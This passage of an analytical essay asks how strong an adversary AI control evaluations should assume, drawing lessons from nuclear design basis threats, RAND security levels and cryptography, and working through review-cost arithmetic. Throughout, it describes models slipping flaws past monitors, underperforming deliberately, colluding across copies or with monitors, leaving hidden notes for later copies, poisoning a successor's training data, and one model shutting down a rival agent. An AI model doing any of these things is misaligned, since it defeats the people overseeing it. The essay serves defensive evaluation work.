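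To describe the attacker, officials collect evidence about real groups and exclude those that lack either the ability to cause serious harm or any motive to do so. They are told to be wary of excluding a highly capable group only because it seems to lack a motive. They then combine the remaining groups into a few types. The IAEA warns against giving one type the most extreme features of several groups, and asks for features that could realistically occur together. This avoids setting every feature of an opponent at its 95th percentile.

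The guidance also tells officials to ignore a plant's existing security when they judge what an attacker can do. Otherwise they might leave an attacker out of the description because a fence would stop it, and the operator might then remove the fence because none of the attackers described made it necessary. The coding company would make the same mistake if it dropped a check because its model had never managed to evade it.

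### Insiders who work together

An AI model working for a company is more like an employee than an intruder, because the company has given it access. The US rule covers passive insiders, who provide information, and active insiders, who might disable alarms or join the attack.

Earlier versions of the design basis threat assumed a much weaker attacker. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in the 1990s the threat was one team of three people with a single passive insider. This had barely changed since the 1970s, when the conventional wisdom was that the authorities would detect any conspiracy of more than a few people.

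The argument that larger conspiracies are more likely to be exposed has some merit. If each conspirator has a 5 per cent chance of giving the plot away, a team of three has a 14 per cent chance of exposure and a team of 19 has a 62 per cent chance. But 19 hijackers carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001. After the attacks, NRC staff still used a version of this argument when they decided against a larger attacking force than the one they recommended.

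The need to recruit accomplices limits copies of a model less than it limits a human plotter. A human has to recruit people one at a time, and any of them might refuse or go to the police. A company starts the copies of a model itself, and in the attack on Hugging Face, most of the agents active on the message board joined in with little persuasion.

The IAEA asks officials to consider how many insiders there might be, whether they would be active or violent, and whether they would collude with outsiders. Operators then have to include every credible form of collusion in the attack scenarios they plan for. The equivalent in a control evaluation is to let copies of the model cooperate with one another, or with a monitor that runs on the same model.

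In 2003 the NRC's commissioners also added a provision that nuclear plants could reduce the likelihood of an active insider through background checks, substance abuse tests, psychological evaluations and regular reviews. The provision uses evidence about whether an insider will attempt an attack, and control evaluations deliberately set that kind of evidence aside.

Screening is also less effective against copies of a model than against people. Suppose each employee who passes has a 1 in 100 chance of being disloyal, and an attack needs two particular employees. If the chances are independent, both are disloyal 1 time in 10,000. Two copies of one model had the same training, so if one has a hidden goal, the other probably has it too. If each copy also has a 1 in 100 chance of having a hidden goal, the chance that both do is close to 1 in 100.

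### The dispute after 2001

After the September 2001 attacks, the NRC's staff drafted a stronger design basis threat. They based the number of attackers on the size of known terrorist cells worldwide. In January 2003, while still analysing intelligence, they sent the draft to the nuclear industry and others for comment. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected to three main parts of the draft.

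| Part of the attacker | Industry's objection | Result in April 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | A bomb that large was improbable, and some sites lacked the land to keep it far enough away | Staff reduced it to the size the industry proposed |
| Weapons | Defending against one of them would cost each site $1–7 million, then up to $2 million a year | Staff removed several, and the commissioners removed two more |
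| Active, violent insider | Each site would need $2–8 million for equipment and $5 million a year for personnel | Staff kept it, and the commissioners added the provision on screening |

The industry estimated that defending against an insider at the country's 65 sites would cost a total of $130–520 million for equipment and $325 million a year for personnel. It said it had already spent more than $1.2 billion on security improvements since September 2001. People outside the industry may not have checked these estimates, and an industry's estimates of regulatory costs can be too high, as PVC manufacturers' were by a wide margin in the 1970s.

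GAO found that the process "created the appearance" that the industry's objections had caused the changes, but it did not establish that they had. It noted that the staff had adopted changes the industry wanted although the intelligence had not changed. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, telling Congress that the audit detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence".

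NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis of the intelligence and to whether the required defences were reasonable. The second reason supports part of the critics' case, because it means that the difficulty of stopping an attacker affected how the staff described the attacker, even if nobody yielded to pressure.

The commissioners' decisions were also hard to understand. The staff had reported that one of the two weapons the commissioners removed had turned up in weapons caches in the United States, and that the other had appeared in captured terrorist training videos. One commissioner considered these weapons typical of an enemy of the United States. Another accepted that their use had become more likely, but wanted to know whether a private guard force could reasonably defend against them, a question for which the commissioners had no agreed test.

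The US Department of Energy, which runs comparable sites, used similar intelligence on the size of terrorist cells, but its design basis threat included several weapons that the NRC's did not. The evidence about attackers therefore left considerable room for judgement.

GAO accepted that commissioners could consider cost and feasibility, but wanted them to adopt explicit criteria for doing so. NRC replied that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners. GAO also wanted an office other than the threat assessment staff to hear the industry's views, and later recorded that NRC had moved the initial evaluation of outside comments to another branch.

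The IAEA also allows cost to reduce the assumed strength of the attacker, but only after officials have described the credible attackers. A reader with both descriptions can then see how much of the reduction is due to cost. A software company that doesn't want to pay for more reviews is similarly tempted to describe its model as unskilled. It could remove that temptation by having different people estimate the model's skill and the cost of the safeguards.

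In 2005, Congress required NRC to consider 12 factors in revising the design basis threat, including modern weapons and attackers with sophisticated knowledge of how a plant operates (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The resulting rule, NRC's *Design Basis Threat*, imposed requirements similar to those of 2003. It covered attacks by land, water and internet but not by air (World Nuclear News, *NRC updates terrorism regulations*). NRC considered defence against air attack mainly the government's job. But plants could not ignore air attacks just because the design basis threat left them out. A separate rule in 2009 required plants to have procedures for responding to aircraft threats (Congressional Research Service, *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, 2014).

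### What mock attacks test

NRC tests plants with mock attacks called force-on-force inspections. A professional team tries to reach equipment whose destruction would release radiation, and both sides use lasers to simulate gunfire. The team may use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat. An inspection typically includes three attacks over three days. In 2006, GAO reported that NRC was starting to inspect each site every three years instead of every eight. It had so far completed inspections at 20 of the 65 sites, and those 20 had generally performed well.

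The defence at one site was much less convincing. Attackers got into the protected area in all three exercises and may have reached their targets in two. NRC noted that guards left their outer posts in two of the exercises once they had accounted for as many attackers as the design basis threat specified. A real force could have been larger than that. The owner spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, and the site passed a second inspection.

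The guards' mistake shows a risk of telling the people being tested how strong an opponent the test assumes. If engineers at the coding company know that the red team plays at most three copies of the model, they may stop looking after they catch three.

The exercises were artificial in other ways that helped the guards. Sites had 8 to 12 weeks' notice, attacks tended to start soon after the agreed period began, and at one inspection an employee's gestures may have revealed the targets. Each exercise also ended as soon as the guards won, so a strong outer defence could leave the inner one untested. Industry representatives themselves suggested letting the attackers continue.

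A successful defence in these exercises is little evidence that a plant could stop a stronger attacker. NRC had approved an option to test some plants beyond the design basis threat, but only if the plant volunteered and had clearly won its first two mock attacks. GAO concluded that a plant's ability to defend itself was essentially limited to attacks similar to the one described in the design basis threat.

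### A scale of attackers

A single design basis threat divides attackers into those a plant must stop and those it need not. The research organisation RAND offers a scale instead. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, considers how to protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, from theft. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a company whose chief executive was one of the researchers, the team identified 38 ways to attack and estimated how feasible each would be for different classes of attacker. The classes range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded operations by nation states. The most capable class covers the top-priority operations of the world's leading cyber powers.

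The researchers then defined five security levels, each with a preliminary benchmark for the protection it requires. A company can use these levels to state which attackers it expects to stop and which it does not. For a control evaluation, the coding company might similarly report that a clumsy opponent gets 1 in 200 flaws through, a competent one 1 in 20, and the strongest its red team can play 3 in 10.

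A scale leaves the choice of level to the company. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later adaptation that covers research ideas as well as stored files, lists 44 ways to attack and matches five security levels to five levels of attacker. It calls its framework "conditional rather than prescriptive" because it describes the security needed against a given attacker but does not require anyone to prepare for that attacker.

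Attackers are also easier to rank when they differ mainly in money and people. A state agency can usually do everything a lone criminal can, and more. AI models are harder to rank because their abilities are less even, and a model near the top in programming could be near the bottom in stealth.

### Limits on computing power

Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows the system, following Kerckhoffs's principle, but they limit the attacker's computing power. In a common definition, an encryption scheme is (t, ε)-secure if no attacker can break it with probability greater than ε in at most t steps of computation. The designer sets t far above the number of steps any real attacker could perform.

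A key of k bits has 2^k possible values, so an attacker who can only guess will try about half of them on average before finding the right one. Suppose the attacker can make 10^18 guesses a second.

| Key length | Average time to find the key |
|---|---|
| 56 bits | 0.04 seconds |
| 80 bits | 7 days |
| 128 bits | 5 trillion years |

Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work but adds very little to the user's. Even if attackers' computing power doubled every four months, the 48 bits between the last two rows would take 16 years to use up. In the earlier calculation for AI models, a hundredfold safety margin lasted 27 months at the same rate. Large margins would also add much more work for a control evaluator, because preparing for a stronger opponent can multiply the hours of review.

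The cryptographer's limit holds only if guessing the key is the best attack. A mathematical shortcut or a stolen key could make even a long key useless. Still, people can measure computing power. Stealth has no unit of measurement, so an evaluator can't set a limit on it and multiply that limit by a large safety factor.

### Present AI rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company intends to comply with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It also serves as the public summary of OpenAI's safety and security framework under the Code, which OpenAI says covers how it assesses and reduces severe risks and protects its models from cyber attacks. This account of the Code does not mention any attacker strength that developers must assume.

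OpenAI's framework does describe how dangerous a model might be. For loss of control, it has three tiers:

| Tier | Ability at work | Ability to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks, but below the level of expert humans | Deceives only in narrow situations, after heavy prompting |
| 2 | Broadly matches an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
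| 3 | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion |

The tiers classify the model and do not set the strength of the red team. OpenAI mentions red teaming and stress tests of its safeguards, but does not specify how much skill, knowledge or coordination the opponent should have. It also calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except for risks related to AI self-improvement.

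An evaluator could base an opponent on the description of tier 2, whose examples include hiding flaws that survive expert review. But whether a model evades detection depends on the detection methods in use. If OpenAI improved its monitors, the same model might drop a tier, then move back up if OpenAI relaxed them. The IAEA's rule against counting existing security is meant to prevent this kind of circularity.

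Other parts of the framework allow for error. OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. When it accepts a risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for doing so might no longer hold. Barrett and colleagues wanted something similar from DeepMind's safety case.

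### How far the nuclear example carries over

A control evaluation could copy four things the nuclear regulator does. The regulator describes the attacker in writing, makes someone responsible for stopping it, tests the defences and revises the description. A RAND study of nuclear, chemical and health care security identifies similar foundations for getting companies to comply with security standards, and adds enforcement. OpenAI's framework has written tiers, names the companies and boards responsible, and includes regular reviews. Its main gap is in testing, because a reader can't tell how strong an opponent the safeguards have been tested against.

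The assumed strength of the attacker would have to be revised more often for AI. The IAEA suggests a review every 12 to 18 months, with extra reviews after important events. If a model's ability doubled every four months, it would grow 8-fold to 23-fold between regular reviews. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models, and at that rate ability could still nearly triple between decisions. It also plans updates when further training materially changes a model's capabilities.

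Human attackers seldom change as quickly as AI models. In 2006, GAO still cited the 1995 Oklahoma City bomb as the largest vehicle bomb used in the United States. An AI company may replace its model several times a year, and every copy gains the new abilities at once.

Officials can study human attackers through intelligence and past attacks. The NRC's staff left out some weapons because terrorists had rarely used them. The staff had very little information about threats to nuclear plants themselves, so they had to extrapolate from attacks on other targets. There are few past cases of AI models causing serious harm, so a tactic's absence from that record is little reason to exclude it. AI evaluators can at least test the potential attacker directly, though the model may deliberately underperform.

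Unlike plant owners, who do not create the terrorists they defend against, an AI developer builds and sells the model it must guard against. It also usually supplies most of the evidence about how dangerous the model is. GAO was concerned that an industry might have influenced a regulator's view of the attacker, but a developer that sets its own assumption about the opponent's strength does so without a separate regulator.

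An AI company also can't assume that the state will deal with any opponent above its threshold. Police and soldiers can come to a power plant, but they can't review 1,000 code changes a day. If the coding company's safeguards can't handle its model, its remaining options are to give the model less access or stop running it, whereas a power plant can't switch off its attackers.

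## How should an evaluator choose the opponent?

No regulator tells most AI developers which opponent to assume, so their evaluators have to choose one. They could assume the worst case every time, match the opponent to the model's measured ability, make it stronger than that by some margin, or test against several opponents and let the decision-maker weigh the results.

The choice of opponent can change the coding company's review time tenfold. In the signal detection example, the engineers need 146 hours a day to miss only 5 per cent of a clumsy opponent's flawed tasks. If the company adds a margin and prepares for the skilled opponent, they need 929 hours. In the worst case, a flawed task looks exactly like an honest one, so the monitor is useless and the engineers have to read 95 per cent of all tasks, which takes 1,583 hours.

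| Policy | What the evaluator needs to know | How it fails | When it is the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always assume the worst case | What the model cannot reach | The company refuses useful work and neglects cheap safeguards | One success could do irreversible harm, or caution costs little |
| Match measured ability | The model's true best performance | The tests miss an ability, or the model improves | People notice errors and can undo them cheaply |
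| Match and add a margin | The same, plus how wrong the tests could be and how fast models improve | A single release uses up the margin | The skill has a scale, and retests come before the margin runs out |
| Report several opponents | A miss rate for each, and rough odds of meeting each | The decision-maker picks the convenient result | Safeguards rank differently against different opponents |

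### What each policy asks of the evaluator

Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* defends worst-case assumptions partly because some abilities, such as planning against safeguards and coordinating without communication, are very hard to measure. A model may hide such an ability unless evaluators train a copy to show its best, but that training may teach the copy the ability they wanted to measure. The post also explains that Redwood's early control work was only partly worst-case, because the researchers assumed excellent planning but measured how often a model could write a flaw that got past the safeguards.

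The same post concedes that this policy undervalues safeguards that are easy to implement but work only if the model has some weakness. Its author would make worst-case assumptions in about half of control research and use judgement to give those safeguards extra weight.

Matching the opponent to the model's measured ability requires the least reviewing but the most evidence. For example, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 argued that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment, citing the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. A red team that represents such a model must be at least as good as the model at getting past safeguards, or its failures are little evidence that the model would fail too. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) calls for a red team that is better than the model, but its authors knew of no reliable way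 to show that a red team meets this standard. Barrett and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop working for the most capable models, and cite the attack on Hugging Face as a sign of this.

An evaluator can add a margin by giving the red team advantages. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, the red team can search a list of forbidden requests for the easiest ones, and it learns its score after every submission. Barrett and colleagues included a margin in their description of the opponent for a fictional robot maker. This opponent writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, has read the whole review process and can spread a flaw over any number of changes. Its only stated limit is that it can't alter the machines that run the checks or the record that traces each change to an approved request. The opponent is therefore close to the worst case in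 skill, knowledge and patience, and the company can verify the limit on its access.

Another Redwood Research post describes one way to report results against several opponents. The evaluator lists reasons why a model might be more dangerous in use than in tests, such as scheming, poisoned training data or rare misbehaviour, and assigns each a probability. The red team builds a conservative stand-in for each. This policy is the most informative, but it requires several tests instead of one and still depends on the evaluator's choice of probabilities.

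### When does the stricter setting pay?

The coding company can compare two thresholds without knowing how likely an attempt is. Preparing for the skilled opponent instead of the clumsy one takes 783 more hours a day, which costs $78,300 at $100 an hour. It cuts the share of the skilled opponent's flaws that get through from 44 to 5 per cent, a reduction of 39 percentage points. The stricter threshold pays if

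attempts per day × harm per success × 0.39 > $78,300.

The expected harm from such attempts, before any safeguard stops them, therefore has to exceed about $200,000 a day. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* sets the lower limit for severe financial harm at $1 billion. If one success would cost that much, the threshold pays for itself if attempts come more often than once in about 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years. If one success would cost $10 million, the robot maker's limit, attempts have to come more often than once in 50 days.

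A decision usually covers a fixed period. Over 90 days, the extra reviews cost about $7 million. With $1 billion at stake, the reviews are worth buying if the chance of one skilled attempt in that period is above 1.8 per cent.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Expected harm a day at which the strict threshold pays | Days between attempts, for a $1 billion harm |
|---|---|---|
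| None | $200,000 | 5,000 |
| Reviews cost $200 an hour | $400,000 | 2,500 |
| Reviews take five minutes instead of ten | $100,000 | 10,000 |
| A better monitor raises d by 1 for both opponents | $79,000 | 12,600 |
| The skilled opponent is better (d = 1) | $185,000 | 5,400 |
| The skilled opponent is worse (d = 2) | $218,000 | 4,600 |
| Engineers catch 90% of the flaws they read under the lenient threshold but 70% under the strict one | $480,000 | 2,100 |

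The opponent's exact skill hardly matters here. A more skilled saboteur requires more reviews, but those reviews also stop more flaws that would otherwise get through, and the two effects nearly cancel. An evaluator unsure whether d is 1 or 2 can focus instead on the odds of an attempt, the size of the harm and the engineers' concentration.

The company can also choose a threshold between the two. Cutting the skilled opponent's miss rate from 44 to 20 per cent takes 279 of the 783 hours and is worth the cost once expected harm reaches about $115,000 a day. Cutting it further to 5 per cent takes the other 504 hours and is worth the cost only above $336,000 a day. At $200,000 a day, the strict and lenient thresholds have the same total cost, and the threshold with a 20 per cent miss rate costs about $20,000 a day less than either.

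The calculation leaves out the gain against the clumsy opponent, whose miss rate falls from 5 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. If there are eight clumsy attempts for every skilled one, and they would do equal harm, counting this gain doubles the benefit of the strict threshold. The calculation also treats each attempt as isolated. If every attempt has the same chance of being caught, a model that keeps trying until it is caught would get an average of 0.79 flaws through under the lenient threshold and 0.05 under the strict one. The strict threshold then stops an average of 0.74 flaws per scheming model, instead of 0.39 per attempt.

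However, about 4,700 more harmless tasks a day have to wait for an engineer. If each wait costs $10, the required harm rises from $200,000 to about $320,000 a day. The company may also count only its own losses when most of the harm would fall on its customers, which would make the lenient threshold look better than it is.

### Two cases

Suppose the company uses the model for internal tools, keeps every old version and can usually undo a bad change for $50,000. The strict threshold would then be worth its cost only if the skilled opponent made more than four attempts a day. In this case, it seems right to match the opponent to the model's measured ability, with a modest margin.

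This conclusion depends on someone noticing the damage. If 1 missed flaw in 100 stays hidden until it costs $10 million, the average harm per missed flaw is about $150,000, and two-thirds of that comes from the hidden ones. The strict threshold would then be worth its cost once there were about four attempts every three days. The company should therefore be most cautious about anything that could make an error permanent. It can assume a worst-case opponent when it tests whether the model can reach the backups or send out customers' data, and a realistic one in its other tests.

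In Barrett and colleagues' account of reversal, the robot maker suspends an instance confirmed to have been scheming, removes from every build everything the instance contributed since the last clean version, and checks that work again. Flaws remain in products already shipped, so the company also has to audit those products and perhaps recall them.

If the model can change the code or data used to train its successor, a limit on what the present model can do is less reassuring, because a more capable successor could carry out the rest of the plan. Anthropic (2025) included backdoors that help future misaligned models, and poisoned training data, among its pathways to catastrophic harm. The harm may also appear only after people rely on the successor or have used it to build the next safeguards. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats,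 and a control evaluation should too.

Worst-case assumptions can require little reading here because they need to cover only a small part of the work. If 200 of the 10,000 daily tasks involve training, engineers can read all 200 in 33 hours. Against the skilled opponent, the extra reading compared with the lenient threshold is worth its cost if a $1 billion attempt occurs more often than once in about 145,000 days, or 400 years. Nobody could show from a model's past behaviour that its attempts are rarer than that.

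Reading everything helps only if the engineers can recognise the harm. They may find a backdoor in 50 lines of code, but they can't read millions of training examples, and a poisoned one may look harmless. If the company has no test that would find such poisoning, it should keep the model away from the data. It should also avoid relying on checks that the model helped to build. Barrett and colleagues apply a similar rule to the robot maker's testing tools, because a tool the agent wrote may miss the same cases as the agent's code.

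### Which limits to credit, and until when

Neither case requires the same setting for all of the opponent's abilities. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview has separate sections on the model's ability to reason without writing its thoughts down, to keep secrets, and to act carefully and decisively. An evaluator can likewise decide for each ability which weaknesses the test may assume the real model has. Each assumption needs an expiry date and an event that would end it sooner.

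| Part of the opponent | Limit to credit | For how long | What should withdraw the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Measured performance plus a margin | Half the time the margin should last, counted from the test | A new model, tool or permission; a perfect score on the hardest test; signs of deliberate underperformance |
| Knowledge | Ignorance of today's selection and current settings | Until the next change of settings | A leak, or a copy that opens the settings file |
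| Coordination | Isolation that the company has checked | While the checks continue | One unauthorised message, or new shared storage |
| Patience | Limits the company imposes, such as short jobs and no lasting memory | While the rules stay in force | Longer jobs, lasting memory, or training on the model's own past work |

**Skill.** By the earlier expiry calculation, a fourfold margin lasts eight months if ability doubles every four months, so the credit should end after four months. Barrett and colleagues limit the robot maker's safety case to three months. If the model, surrounding software or permissions change, the agent can only propose changes, not merge code that has passed review, until the new combination passes the tests.

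Evaluators should not assume a weaker opponent on the basis of tests run before a model was trained not to scheme. Redwood's post on conservative assumptions points out that such training tends to remove incompetent schemers and leave competent ones, so the earlier tests may understate the skill of any schemer that remains.

**Knowledge.** The evaluator should assume that the opponent knows the design, because its secrecy is too fragile to rely on, for the reasons given earlier. The evaluator can assume that the opponent doesn't know the settings or the day's selection.

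Copies of a model do not always cooperate as the Hugging Face attackers did. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* describes an experiment in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival. An evaluator can't rely on rivalry to limit coordination without knowing the copies' goals, which control evaluations treat as unknown. Isolation between copies is a better limit to rely on because the company can inspect it.

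A model's good behaviour so far is no evidence that it is impatient, so an evaluator should assume that only constraints the company imposes limit how long it can wait. Anthropic's Mythos Preview update has a section on constraints that stop complex plans from spreading. If each job ends within a day and leaves no memory, the model has to finish its plan that day or leave it in notes that the next copy reads. The company can search for such notes but may not recognise them.

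According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic revised its assessment of one chemical and biological risk after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. When a company discovers such a gap, it should withdraw the credit retroactively to the day the gap opened and recheck the work it has accepted since then.

The company also needs a fallback it can use on the same day. Since it can't hire 98 engineers overnight, it can cut the number of tasks from 10,000 a day to about 1,570, which the 18 engineers who handle the lenient threshold can check against the strict one. A company that finds this cut unacceptable should say so before it credits the limit, because it is unlikely to withdraw the credit later.

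### Invented probabilities

Someone still has to judge whether the chance of an attempt is above or below the break-even figure, and critics can fairly call any such estimate a guess. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case declined to publish point estimates of how strongly the test results supported its claims, because the necessary judgements were too subjective. Barrett and colleagues set the robot maker's limit at a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm in three months, and list the lack of any derivation for this figure as an open problem.

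Incident counts can give a very loose starting point. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other case as severe. Four cases in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million. At that rate, a company with 10,000 tasks a day would have one incident about every 33 years.

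An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which internet access seemed possible found three of the incidents but missed the fourth. At the rate it found, 1 in 47,000, the company would have an incident every five days. The two rates differ by a factor of about 2,600, and the right one depends on which transcripts resemble the company's work. None of these figures measures how often models scheme, since all four incidents began with someone else's configuration error.

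The break-even calculation makes this uncertainty easier to handle because the evaluator needs only a range of estimates. If everyone's estimate for the next three months is between 3 and 20 per cent, the strict threshold is worth its cost for a $1 billion harm, and nobody has to settle the exact figure. If the estimates run from 0.1 to 10 per cent, they fall on both sides of the 1.8 per cent break-even point, and the company has to decide openly how much weight to give the highest. It could also choose the middle threshold while it gathers evidence. The decision still depends on a guess, but readers can see what that guess is.

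### Pressure to choose the cheap opponent

The lenient threshold saves the company about $29 million a year. An evaluator can secure that saving with one sentence describing the model as clumsy, so the company has a strong motive to prefer that description.

An evaluator can also choose too weak an opponent by honest mistake. Redwood warns that if developers are allowed to argue from a model's weaknesses, they could run many weak experiments and pick the ones that happened to suggest safety. If a company runs ten independent, uninformative tests, each with a 20 per cent chance of seeming to reveal a useful weakness, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will.

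In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in 2026, as saying that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". This is a general complaint about the setting in which evaluators work. It is not evidence about any particular test, because the quoted passage does not accuse anyone of choosing a weak opponent.

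A company can reduce the pressure by listing its tests in advance, publishing all the results and using the stricter setting until it has evidence for a limit. Managers who want the cheaper setting then have a reason to pay for better evidence. Outside reviewers help if they are free to publish. Anthropic could have vetoed Jurkovic and colleagues' review of its misalignment case, although the reviewers expect different terms in future. A company determined to ignore these measures could still do so, which is the strongest practical argument for having someone else choose the opponent.

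### Comparing results

If each company describes its own realistic opponent, they lose the common standard that worst-case testing provides. Redwood's post argues that assuming the model picks the best available strategy is harder to manipulate than any alternative assumption, even when finding that strategy takes more computation than a model could plausibly do internally.

Evaluators could report two figures for each monitor, one against an opponent that every company uses and one against an opponent that fits the company's own model and access. The first would make monitors comparable across companies, and the second would inform the company's decision. Both figures need to be measured at the same false alarm rate, since any monitor can catch nearly everything by flagging nearly everything. Companies would eventually tune their monitors to the shared opponent, as the designers of Go programs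 did with known attacks, so whoever maintains it would have to keep changing it. Results from different years would then be only roughly comparable.

Developers could also help their customers choose comparable opponents. Barrett and colleagues want developers to publish capability results that customers can use to set the opponent's strength in their own tests, and to tie each result to a particular model version and configuration. Two companies using the same model would then start from the same estimate of its skill and would have to explain any difference in the opponents they chose.
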